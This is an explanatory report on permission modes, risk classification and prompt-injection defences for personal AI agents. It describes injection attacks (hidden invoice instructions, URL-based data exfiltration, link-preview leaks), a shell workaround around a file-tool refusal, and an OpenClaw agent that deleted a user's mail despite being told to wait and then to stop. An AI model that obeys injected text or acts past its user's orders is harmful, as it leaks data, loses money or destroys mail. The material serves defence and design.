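# Supervised and delegated execution in personal AI agents: what to keep local, what to propose first and what to hand over

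## Personal agents, the places they are instructed from and the ways they can act

A personal AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act for one person on that person's accounts, files and devices. A chatbot can explain an electricity bill, but an agent with the right access can also find the bill in the person's mail, compare it with last month's and pay it, all on a schedule and unattended. The agent needs logins and often a card number to do this, so anyone who sets one up has to decide what it may do without asking and where it may take further instructions from.

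The main consumer agents of late 2026 are Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini Spark, OpenAI's Dots, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* cites market data that put Muse at more than 2.5 million downloads since its September 8 launch.

### The agent loop

All of these products run some version of the same loop. When an instruction comes in, the software around the model places it in the context window, the limited text the model can take into account at one time, along with a list of available tools. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one operation, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The software runs the operation and adds the result to the context. The model reads the updated context and responds again, and these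 steps repeat until it produces a final answer or something stops the loop.

The model only produces text, and ordinary software carries out its tool calls, so another program can intervene between the request and the action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built such a program for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard by which agents discover and call tools. The program is a proxy between the agent and its tools that forwards each call, blocks it or holds it for the user's decision. Software in this position is called an enforcement point. Its rules apply regardless of what the model's context contains. However, Yan's version relies on a second model to label the tools, and a confident but wrong label can cause the proxy to apply the wrong rule.

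The context window also fills up. When a session nears the limit, the software compacts it by having a model write a summary that replaces the older messages. Anything the summary leaves out of them is no longer in the context from the next turn of the loop.

### Instruction, software and effect

Joan, for example, runs a picture-framing shop and has an agent with access to her mail, calendar, files and a payment card. She can instruct it from an app on the shop's computer or through a chat on her phone, and a schedule in the cloud triggers it at seven every morning. The app, the chat and the schedule are surfaces, places from which someone or something instructs or triggers the agent. The chat and the schedule are remote surfaces, because Joan uses them away from the shop computer, where the agent's most powerful tools run.

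The words "local" and "remote" are ambiguous because they can refer to where an instruction comes from, where the software runs or where the effect occurs. When Joan texts her agent from the train and asks it to delete a folder of old scans, the instruction comes from her phone, but the software runs in the shop and the files are deleted from the shop's disk. When she is back at her desk and tells it to decline a meeting, the instruction and the software are both in the shop, but the effect is on a calendar server and in somebody else's inbox. The seven o'clock run may not involve any of her machines.

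OpenClaw can take instructions from one place and act in another. Its gateway, an always-on process, receives messages from Telegram, WhatsApp or Slack and lets the agent run local tools, from shell commands to a web browser, according to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026). *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that the gateway also handles timed jobs and webhooks (automatic signals from other services). So an agent on someone's own computer can start work without a person instructing it at that moment. Muse and Gemini Spark run on virtual machines in the cloud, and Shivam, in *Chatbots to always-on AI*, reports that both keep working after the owner puts the phone away.

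In this report, local execution means carrying out an action on the user's own machine using the credentials stored there, though the model may still run in a vendor's data centre. An email sent from the user's machine is as hard to take back as one sent from the cloud.

### One invoice, four modes

A glass supplier emails Joan an invoice for $640, due on Friday. She tells the agent, "Deal with this invoice." The agent's next step depends on the mode it is working in.

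If the agent is read-only, it can retrieve information but cannot change, send, spend or delete anything. It finds the matching order, reports that the amounts agree and gives the due date, and Joan pays the bill herself.

In propose-first mode, the agent prepares an exact action, and a separate component runs it only after approval. For example, Joan sees a proposed payment of $640 to a particular account number, with a reference and a date. The agent has no means of paying. If she approves, the separate component makes only that payment.

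In supervised execution, the agent carries out the action itself while a person approves or watches it and can stop it. For example, Joan sits at the shop computer while the agent opens the supplier's payment page and fills in the form. The agent pauses before pressing the last button, and Joan either lets it continue or closes the window.

In delegated execution, the agent acts within limits the person has set in advance, without asking for approval each time. Joan decided months ago that the agent may pay this supplier, at this account number, up to $700 a month until the end of the year. The invoice is within those limits, so the agent pays it and logs the payment. If the invoice were for $900, the agent would propose the payment to her instead of making it.

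Her four words are the same each time, and nothing in them picks the mode. Whoever configures the agent has to pick it beforehand.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides the range slightly differently, into five levels: observe only, analyse and propose, act after human approval, act alone within a bounded authority, and pass bounded authority on to subordinate agents. Joan's read-only agent is already at the second level, since comparing an invoice with an order is analysis. The paper presents the levels as specific to its own scheme.

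### Prompt injection

The invoice can also contain instructions. Prompt injection is text that somebody puts in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions instead of the user's. It works because the owner's request and the supplier's document both reach the model as text in its context window. In CNA's *What's an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?*, Heng Chuansong, a researcher at the security firm Cloudsine, described a version that uses white text on a white page. A person sees an ordinary invoice, while the agent also reads an order to send the money elsewhere or skip a safety check. Heng's team tried this in a simulated bank, on a system not considered especially vulnerable, and the agent redirected the funds. In Joan's shop, the damage would depend on the agent's mode. A read-only agent might give her a false report. An agent allowed to use the card without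 approval could lose her the money, unless payments were restricted to a fixed account number.

### The policy and its ancestry

Under the policy studied here, remote surfaces may read information or propose actions, and high-impact actions run only under supervision on the user's own machine. A few recurring low-risk tasks run within fixed limits without needing approval each time.

A high-impact action is one that is harmful if wrong, hard to undo, visible to others or able to widen the agent's own permissions. Under the policy, Joan can ask the agent from the train which bills are due and have it draft a payment, but the $640 payment can't leave her account until she is back at the shop computer. The agent might file newsletters on its morning schedule without her involvement.

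This pattern comes from practice and has no official standard behind it, but parts of it appear elsewhere. Muse and Gemini Spark require approval for certain actions, such as sending emails or making purchases (Shivam, *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*), though neither ties those actions to the owner's own machine. In November 2026, three Singapore government agencies issued guidance on personal agents. According to CNA, it tells users to keep control over important actions and to avoid connecting bank accounts at all, and the advice on bank accounts is stricter than the policy.

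Grading how much a machine does on its own is a much older idea that comes from undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate remote vehicles and their manipulator arms, and set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level the human does everything, near the middle the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at the highest the computer acts and disregards the human. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale in 2000 by giving separate levels to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These separate levels matter for Joan, whose agent can be fully automatic at reading mail and barely automatic at paying for glass. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the line from these scales through the levels of driving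 automation to current schemes for AI agents.

One of those schemes, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), describes each level by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. The policy follows this principle but sets the mode separately for each combination of surface and action, so a single agent may work in all four modes on the same day.

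### The inbox incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to check her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started trashing mail anyway. One command, labelled "nuclear option", covered everything older than February 15 that was not on a keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm Yue asked from her phone what was going on, told the agent not to do that, and twice told it to stop. It kept issuing commands, and she had to run to her Mac mini to end it. Willison (2026), a software developer's weblog, reproduces her posts about the incident.

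The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The routine had worked on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the summary lost the original instruction.

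Yue sent the order from a phone, and the software ran on her own machine and acted on her mail account. Local execution prevented nothing and helped only at the end, because the computer was close enough for her to run to. Tom's Hardware reports that readers later told her a plain "stop" message is hard-coded into OpenClaw. If they were right, ordinary software would have handled the single word "stop", whereas "Stop don't do anything" went to the model as more text.

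A laboratory test supports Yue's explanation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message such as "continue" restarted it without authorizing any deletion, and it deleted mail in 30 sessions. The compaction summary had dropped the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted mail in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 in which the summary kept it.

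That evidence comes from one model and one mailbox. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks, each of which paired a rule, such as not emailing outsiders, with a later request that would break it. No model broke a rule that was still in its full context. After one compaction, models broke the rules 30% of the time overall, ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. They broke house rules far more often than norms that models absorb in training, such as keeping social security numbers private. "Ask me before you delete anything" is a house rule. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examines real coding sessions, in which compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

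Developers can reduce this problem. Many products preserve the system message, a standing text, through compaction. In a smaller test by Chen, a rule placed there lost none of its effect, while violations were 50 percentage points more frequent when the same rule was a user instruction. Restoring the rule after every compaction added about 47 tokens and brought violations to zero. Wang and colleagues repeated the "don't act" instruction in the first message after compaction, but the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions.

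A well-kept instruction lowers the risk of overreach, meaning action beyond what the user's request authorized, but a model may still not follow it. Yan likewise concludes from Yue's case that an instruction in the prompt is not an enforced limit. An enforcement point that held every deletion for Yue's approval would have stopped the agent at the first command, regardless of what the summary had lost. It would have had to cover the terminal, because the screenshot that Willison describes shows the agent trashing mail through terminal commands. A check on a "delete email" tool alone would not have blocked any of them.

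## Sorting actions by the harm they can do

An enforcement point can hold every deletion for approval only if something has already labelled each of those calls as a deletion. This label is a risk class, which groups actions by the harm they can do. Rules such as "ask me before anything high-impact" apply after the labelling, and they are of little use to Joan until somebody has decided whether archiving a newsletter counts as high-impact.

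Five features largely determine how an action is sorted: whether anyone can undo it, how much harm a mistake would do, who else will see the result, how sensitive the data is, and whether the user asked for it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains pairs of test scenarios that are meant to differ in only one feature, and several of the examples below come from them.

### Reversibility

In one example, the user tells the agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. The agent can either move a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. The instruction fits both actions equally well. Gmail also has separate operations for moving messages to the trash and deleting them permanently. On the *Method* page for permanent deletion, Google warns developers that it can't be undone and recommends the trash operation instead.

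*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a true undo: a full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is acting must already be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An email in the Trash normally meets all three, but a public post fails the third as soon as somebody reads it.

These conditions define five classes of action: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. "Compensable" means that a further step can reach an acceptable result at a known cost, such as cancelling an order for a fixed fee. Under the suggested policy, an agent may act alone when an action has no effect or is restorable. It asks the user or draws on a pre-approved budget for compensable actions, asks every time when recovery is hard, and never takes an irreversible action on its own.

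Undo commands are less dependable than they look. Waghmare and Sufi tested files in which an agent edited one paragraph and someone else then edited another. Restoring the saved copy to undo the agent's edit wiped out the later work in all four files, while a merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved it. They also closed and reopened browser tabs containing unsaved text. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich editor was lost in all three. These were small tests on made-up files, but they are enough to show that "close tab" can't be given a single risk class, because what is lost depends on the browser and the type of text field.

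### Stakes, visibility and sensitive data

Permanently deleting a temporary cache file and permanently deleting thesis_final.docx are the same irreversible operation, but only the second is a disaster. Pochampally's scenarios also replace "permanently delete" with the milder "remove", so alarming wording does not always signal serious consequences. A filter that looked for alarming words would stop the deletion of the cache file and miss "remove thesis_final.docx".

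It is hard for software to judge from a tool call how much harm an action could do. A payment includes an amount, so a rule can treat $40 of glass cleaner differently from $4,000 of moulding, but a deletion request doesn't show that a document took three years to write. The cautious course is to treat every permanent deletion as high-risk unless the file is in a folder the user has marked as disposable.

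Yan's simulated day with an agent includes everyday actions such as writing a trip itinerary in private notes and posting publicly that the user is going travelling. These two actions differ in who can see the result. Waghmare and Sufi class anything deliberately delivered to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. They are more lenient when an action mainly changes something and notifies people only as a side effect, classing it by the change alone. They concede that another reviewer might count the notification and choose a higher class.

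If Joan moves a meeting, she can move it back to two o'clock, but by then three guests will each have received an email about the change. Under the policy studied here, actions visible to others are high-impact, so a calendar edit needs supervision only if the event has guests.

An action that changes nothing can still expose sensitive data. Looking up the travel time to the airport and reading recent bank transactions are both reads, but the transactions are more sensitive. Yan therefore labels the type of action and the sensitivity of the data separately. The sensitive categories are health, financial and location data, credentials or identity, and personal communications.

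People disagree about how much harm an action can do. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) graded 6,108 tools on five levels of risk. They used the votes of three AI models and reviewed the widest disagreements themselves. A human researcher then graded 150 of the tools without seeing those grades. The researcher's grades matched the originals exactly for 60% of the tools and were within one level for 77%. The larger gaps mostly involved tools with vaguely described access to personal, financial or health data, which the researcher graded more cautiously.

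### Whether the user asked for it

In another of Pochampally's pairs, the agent proposes moving a meeting called Project Sync to 3 pm. One user asked for exactly that ("Move Project Sync to 3 PM"), but the same edit is overreach for the other, who asked the agent to review tomorrow's calendar for conflicts and report back.

Software can't determine from the call alone whether the user asked for the action. A developer can label permanent deletion as irreversible in advance, but can't know then whether Joan will ask for it. A person or a model has to compare the call with her request and judge what the request covers. In Pochampally's tests, models reacted more strongly to a missing request than to any other feature.

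Requesting an action also doesn't make it safer. Yan's simulated day includes a $35 airport ride the user asked for and a $25 lounge pass the user didn't. Both spend money, so they belong in the same risk class, but the lounge pass is also unauthorized. If Joan asks an agent to permanently delete a folder but names the wrong one, the files are still gone.

### One tool, several classes

One way to sort actions is to label each tool once and apply that label to every call. *RATION* (2026) has a model choose the label from the tool's name, description and parameters. The labels are read, write and execute, where execute means starting an interaction with an outside party. The Model Context Protocol has similar optional hints, which a tool's developer can use to mark it as read-only or destructive, for example. By default, a tool without hints counts as one that changes things, may destroy them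 and deals with the outside world.

Such labels are too coarse for an email tool. Joan's agent can use the same tool to send her a reminder or to send her customer list to a stranger, a disclosure she can't take back. With a single label for the tool, the agent would either interrupt her for every reminder or send every message without asking. The class therefore has to depend on the individual call, including arguments such as the recipient, file or amount.

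Waghmare and Sufi start each tool at the class of its broadest effect and lower the class only for narrow, recognized arguments. For Joan, a rule could lower the class of "send" when every recipient is on a list of her own addresses, but it shouldn't do so merely because a message contains no suspicious words. Missing or unexpected arguments leave the class unchanged, and an unknown tool counts as irreversible. Even commands that look harmless need care. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call functions that change it.

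They also compared their own labels with the classes implied by developers' hints, and the two differed for 118 of 481 tools. At the level where their scheme starts to require approval, following the hints would have let 20 tools run without the approval their labels required, and would have required approval for 41 others that their labels allowed to run without it. The comparison doesn't show which were wrong, the labels or the hints. When Sufi reviewed a sample of tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the original labels and 67 were higher.

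Earlier events in the session can also change an action's class. According to the Model Context Protocol's official blog (2026), the risk of an email search tool depends on what else the agent can do with the results. Once a session has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software reclassifies as irreversible any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list.

They applied this rule to 2,158 recorded agent runs. In 29 runs with a successful attack, they could identify the harmful action, and the rule would have held it for approval every time. A simpler rule that separated reading from writing would have caught 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the rule would have produced 1,904 approval requests, only slightly more than the simpler rule's 1,895. But all 11 extra catches came from treating a web page fetch as a possible way for data to leave. When they counted it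 as an ordinary read, the total fell back to 18. The recordings also can't show what an agent would have tried after a refusal.

### Changes to the agent's own permissions

Some small, private and easily reversed changes still belong in the high-impact class. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web service where scientists use coding agents to build and run computations on shared clusters. The agents can edit files in the user's project and data folders without asking, but they always need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory.

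Some files in the home directory control what the computer does later. One is the shell profile, a list of commands that the computer runs whenever the user opens a terminal. Adding a line to it does no immediate harm, and the user can remove the line. But the next time a terminal opens, the added command runs with the user's full rights and without anyone approving it. Restoring the file doesn't undo what the command did.

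The agent's own configuration is another such file. Suppose the $700 monthly limit on Joan's payments to her glass supplier is stored in a settings file. If the agent changes it to $7,000, no money moves that day, but the enforcement point will allow much larger payments from then on. The other rules also work only if the agent can't rewrite them. Waghmare and Sufi similarly argue that a saved copy of a file can't justify putting an edit in a lower harm class if the edit changes access or triggers automation.

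The same reasoning applies to actions that involve no files on the user's machine. A mail-forwarding rule takes one call to create and then sends out every message that arrives. Connecting an app to an account, sharing a folder or scheduling a job also has effects that continue after the call ends.

Commercial products make similar distinctions by file path. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes an agent that edits most files without asking but needs approval to change editor settings, the .git folder and files that control how a program is built. Anthropic's Claude Code has separate rules for writing to protected paths. Anthropic warns that users can still switch to a mode that skips permission prompts, including those for .git and for .claude, which holds the agent's own settings.

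Path rules are of little use if the agent also has unrestricted access to the command line, since a shell command can write to any file the user can. When a Claude Code user turns on auto mode, in which a model reviews actions, the software drops earlier permissions that effectively let the agent run any code, such as blanket shell access. Anthropic says the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the reviewing model, and admits that any list of such permissions will be incomplete.

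PegasusAI Studio also requires approval each time an agent submits a computation to a cluster, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine shell commands. Thareja and colleagues want evidence that an agent can do a type of action reliably without correction before they let it do so unattended, and they haven't yet allowed this for any type of action. So far the service's users have mostly been its developers and close collaborators, and nobody has measured how much harm its folder rule prevents.

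### Testing automatic labels

A personal agent may have access to hundreds of tools from different developers, so having a model sort them would be convenient. Yan tested this on 538 tools from 36 servers. Three people independently labelled 120 of the tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. They saw only each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and their labels agreed closely.

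Yan then prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to label the same tools from the same information, and compared it with three simpler methods. The first looked for action words such as "delete". The second sorted tools into read, write or admin access, like the broad permissions that apps request through OAuth, a common standard for granting access to accounts. The third copied the labels of the other tool with the most similar text.

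| Method | All action labels correct | Main action correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompted model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Action words | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| OAuth-style access levels | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The two columns differ so much because a tool can have several action labels. Yan had used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions. On the other 100, the model got every action label right for 69% and the main action right for 90%. It matched the human labels on data sensitivity for 78% and on effects beyond the user's environment for 87%.

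Labelling errors matter more once a rule depends on the labels. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action using the model's labels, the rules let through 14% of the tools they should have stopped and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11%, because most of the wrong labels had confidence scores above the threshold, and it raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the threshold.

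The model was also inconsistent on hard cases. Yan had it label 10 difficult tools 10 times each, and it gave 5 of them different action labels across runs. It gave 10 clear-cut tools the same labels every time.

The 14% miss rate applies to tools, not to individual calls. Yan's proxy stores each tool's label and reuses it, so a payment tool wrongly labelled as harmless gets past Joan's "never spend" rule every time the agent calls it. The rate could be lower for ordinary consumer tools, since the test set was deliberately hard. It could also be much higher against an attacker, because a dishonest developer can write any description and Yan didn't test descriptions written to mislead. The labels also ignore arguments, so even perfectly accurate ones wouldn't distinguish Joan's reminder from the leaked customer list.

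Yan concludes that the labelling model isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own, and the results support this. A model can usefully suggest a class for a new tool, but the boundary should be a list that a person has checked, with fixed rules for arguments and the highest class for everything unlisted. Checking such a list is realistic for someone like Joan, whose agent needs a few dozen operations at most. Where a mistake could do serious harm, withholding the login or card is safer still, because the agent then can't use it even if an action is mislabelled.

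### Everyday actions in four classes

For a personal agent, four classes are enough to apply the policy. A read retrieves information and changes nothing. A draft creates something new that only the user can see and that has no effect until somebody uses it. A reversible change alters something that the user can restore alone, before any outsider has seen it. Everything else is high-impact, as is any unclassified call. An action with features of several classes belongs to the most serious one.

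The high-impact class is broad. It includes both replying about dinner and permanently deleting a work record, though many people would be happy to let an agent send the reply unsupervised. In Yan's user study, the model acting as automatic reviewer allowed the reply but held back an action that would have moved a promotional email to the Trash. The policy allows a harmless high-impact action to go ahead through a narrow permission for that one task, which leaves the class unchanged.

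Several actions in the table come from Yan's simulated day. Whether the user asked for them is a separate check.

| Action | Class | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox for trip confirmations | Read | Changes nothing |
| Read recent bank transactions | Read (sensitive) | Changes nothing, but exposes financial data to the agent |
| Write an itinerary in private notes | Draft | Only the user can see it |
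| Prepare a supplier payment without sending it | Draft | No money moves |
| Move a promotional email to Trash | Reversible change | The user can restore it |
| Correct the time of an event with no guests | Reversible change | The user can put the old time back |
| Correct the time of an event with guests | High-impact | Other people see the change |
| Send a reply to a dinner host | High-impact | The sender can't take it back once read |
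| Book a $35 airport ride | High-impact | Spends money with an outside company |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | High-impact | The user can't restore it |
| Raise the agent's own payment limit | High-impact | Widens what the agent can do later |

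## Read-only access from remote surfaces, and what it still exposes

Reading is the mildest class of action, so the policy lets Joan's phone chat and morning schedule read without asking her. That is reasonable only if those surfaces can't write and nothing they read can reach an outsider. Leaks are harder to prevent than writes, which are fairly easy to block.

### Enforcing read-only

The simplest step is to remove the write tools, because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, "An agent that cannot send email cannot be hijacked into sending email." The software around the model determines which tools are listed in the model's context, so it can leave out "send" and "delete" whenever an instruction comes from a phone.

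Telling the model not to send is weaker than removing its send tool. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes an attack on a user who wants only a draft reply. The document the agent reads contains a "workflow handoff" note that the task isn't complete until the recipient has the reply, so the agent sends it. If the agent had no send tool, the attack could at most have produced an odd draft.

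An agent with a command line can get around a missing or restricted tool. Willison describes a 2025 attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, in which the file tools refused to open a file of secret keys, so the model printed it with a shell command. The agent's credentials therefore need their own limits, in addition to any limits on its tools.

When Joan connects her agent to her mail, the provider issues an access token, a string that the software attaches to each request in place of her password. The token's scopes determine which operations the provider will accept. Gmail has a read-only scope, and its servers refuse any delete request made with a read-only token, even from the terminal. Summer Yue's agent could not have trashed her mail if such a token had been the only mail credential it could access.

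Providers decide how finely to divide the scopes. Gmail's scope for writing drafts also permits sending, so a phone surface that must never send email has to keep its drafts somewhere else, such as in a notes file. Website logins usually have no scopes, so an agent with a cookie containing sign-in details can do most of what the account's owner can do on that site. Gemini Spark's remote browser saves such cookies for later sessions, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*.

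Each surface also needs its own credentials. If Joan's phone chat and desktop app both feed one process on the shop computer, that process holds the desktop's write token even when a message comes from her phone. It is safer to run the remote surfaces as a separate process, under its own user account that holds only read tokens. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, also recommends placing limits like these outside the model.

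### How an injected email gets data out

Suppose Joan's phone surface has a read-only mail token and a tool for opening web pages, which she uses to check delivery times. Neither can change anything of hers.

Somebody emails the shop to ask for a quote on six frames. The email also contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to find the customer list, add the names and phone numbers to the end of a web address, and open that address to "load the delivery calendar". Joan, who is on the train, asks the agent to summarize her new mail. The agent retrieves the message, and the hidden text enters its context along with her request. If the model follows the hidden instructions, it searches her mail for the list and then opens the address.

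Both steps are reads, but a web server receives the full address of every page a visitor requests. The attacker copies the customer list from the server's log. Meanwhile, Joan gets an accurate summary saying someone wants six frames.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the same mechanism and warns that the request may happen in the background, when software loads an image or previews a link. *Silent Egress* (2026) measured how often automatic link previews caused such leaks in a local test system. The attack produced an unwanted outbound request about 89% of the time, and checks on the agent's written answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The 89% rate is specific to that system, but answer checks should miss such attacks on other systems too, because the answer can look normal even when data has leaked.

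A search tool can leak data in the same way. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), an agent picked up instructions from a malicious website and used the same web search tool to send company data to the attacker's server.

Phone chats can also leak data, because Telegram and Slack fetch a preview of any link in a message. Data in a link can leave as soon as the agent's reply appears, before the user taps anything. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw's default Telegram set-up was exposed to this. One line in the configuration file turns the previews off.

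An agent can leak data even when it emails only its own user. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user's own inbox without approval, and Willison reports that images in those emails could send data to an attacker when the user opened the message. The rule suggested earlier for Joan lowers the risk class of "send" when every recipient is one of her own addresses. That rule is therefore safe only if the message is plain text.

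### Lists of approved addresses

An agent restricted to trusted sites can still leak data. OpenAI points out that many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can begin at a known domain and end at the attacker's. Data can also leak through the trusted site itself. Claude Cowork's approved list included Anthropic's own API, and researchers showed that injected instructions could make the agent upload a user's files there under an attacker's account.

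OpenAI checks the exact address instead. A separate crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, records addresses that are already public. The agent may open those automatically, since an address that existed beforehand is unlikely to contain Joan's customer list. For other addresses, the agent has to find another source or the user sees a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the software may show the user the information about to be sent, or block the request.

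An attacker can learn private information from which addresses an agent opens, even if every address is fixed in advance. Anthropic's web tool could open addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul, who found the flaw, built a site with a page for each letter of the alphabet and instructions for AI assistants to spell out the user's name by moving from page to page, so that each visit revealed one letter. Willison reports that Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests blocking repeat visits to the same address within a session, but says limited leakage would remain possible.

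A stricter option is ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began rolling out to personal accounts in June 2026. It limits outbound requests with fixed rules that no model evaluates. Injected text can still distort an answer but has far fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI's security chief said the mode was not for everyone because it makes the product less useful.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these cases into a design rule. It builds on Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, who warned against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication. Meta's advice is that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

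- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

C is broader than Willison's "external communication", since it also covers deleting a file or changing a setting.

Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads a person's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack works because the bot reads mail from strangers (A), can see the inbox (B) and can send mail (C). Meta describes three ways to stop the attack.

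In the AB version, the bot can read everything but can send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. In the AC version, it can read untrusted mail and send messages but has no access to sensitive data, for example because it runs in a test environment. In the BC version, it can read private data and send messages but processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends.

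None of the three is completely safe. A friend's hacked account can deliver a prompt injection to the BC bot. The AC version has no private data, but it could still send abuse to strangers if it had a live email account, although Meta expects no meaningful harm from it. The AB bot can still send messages, so its safety depends on the recipient list and the person who checks the drafts.

If a task needs all three properties and can't move to a new session with a fresh context window, Meta says the agent should not run autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through human approval or another reliable check. Paying Joan's invoice is such a task. A stranger could have written the invoice, the payment account is sensitive, and paying changes state.

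Meta doesn't present the rule as complete. The rule doesn't cover the agent's mistakes, excessive privileges, or milder results of injection such as a false answer, and a user may confirm a warning without reading it. Meta also admits that the rule suits background tasks poorly, because nobody may be there to approve them.

The rule is meant to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, and they may be getting closer to that. In tests that Anthropic published in August 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious software package that the agent has an ordinary reason to run. The results also may not apply to Joan's agent, because the tests covered a coding tool and her agent reads mail from anyone who has her address.

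### A closed read-only surface

A surface that reads Joan's inbox has both A and B, so it must not have C. Removing "send" and "delete" isn't enough, because opening a web page is also external communication. A read-only surface prevents leaks only if the model can't choose where data goes and can't signal an outsider by picking from a list of permitted destinations.

When Joan uses the agent from her phone, it can read her mail, calendar and files, but it has no browser or web search. The software sends its replies only to one preset chat, as plain text with link previews off. To check a delivery time, she asks a separate session that can open web pages but can't see her mail.

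Meta allows a session to switch once, from browsing the web to reading private data, if the software first disables outside communication. Switching back would be unsafe because the private data and any injected instructions would still be in the context.

Shared memory can undo this separation. The Frontier Model Forum warns that malicious text can stay in an agent's memory and reappear in later work. If both of Joan's sessions use the same notes file, an instruction from an email could be saved there beside her customer list, and the session with web access could later read both. Each session therefore needs its own notes file.

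The agent can still mislead Joan through a closed surface. An injected invoice might lead it to report that the glass supplier has a new account number. Meta counts misinformation among the lower-consequence outcomes, but it could be expensive if Joan approves a payment based on the false report.

### Other people's messages

Closing a surface keeps outside attackers from collecting what the agent reads, but if the model runs in a vendor's data centre, the vendor still receives it. Much of that material was written by other people, and Signal, the encrypted messaging app, and Meta argued publicly about this in November 2026.

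A Meta employee complained internally that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's Signal message, although she didn't recall giving it access to other apps. A Reuters investigation, published by CNA as *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reproduced this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit. When testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, it did so without using Connector, Meta's tool for linking apps. On an Android phone it read the notifications, and on a Mac it combined screenshots with accessibility controls, which Apple provides for people with disabilities. An iPhone blocked the same requests. Muse never broke Signal's encryption, because the messages were already readable on the device.

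Meta said the cases Reuters found were isolated incidents. It said Muse must see and interact with people's computers to work for them, and can access other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant.

Signal's response covered more assistants than Muse. *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (2026), by Signal's president, Whittaker, announced that the app would block screenshots by default on iOS 27, and on Android whenever it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. The main targets are the assistants built into phones, Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini. Whittaker argues that once an assistant captures a chat, Signal can no longer protect anyone in it, and complains that agents such as Muse use accessibility settings as a "skeleton key". Signal wants operating systems to give developers an easy way to keep AI out of their apps, and to document what the agents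 do with the data.

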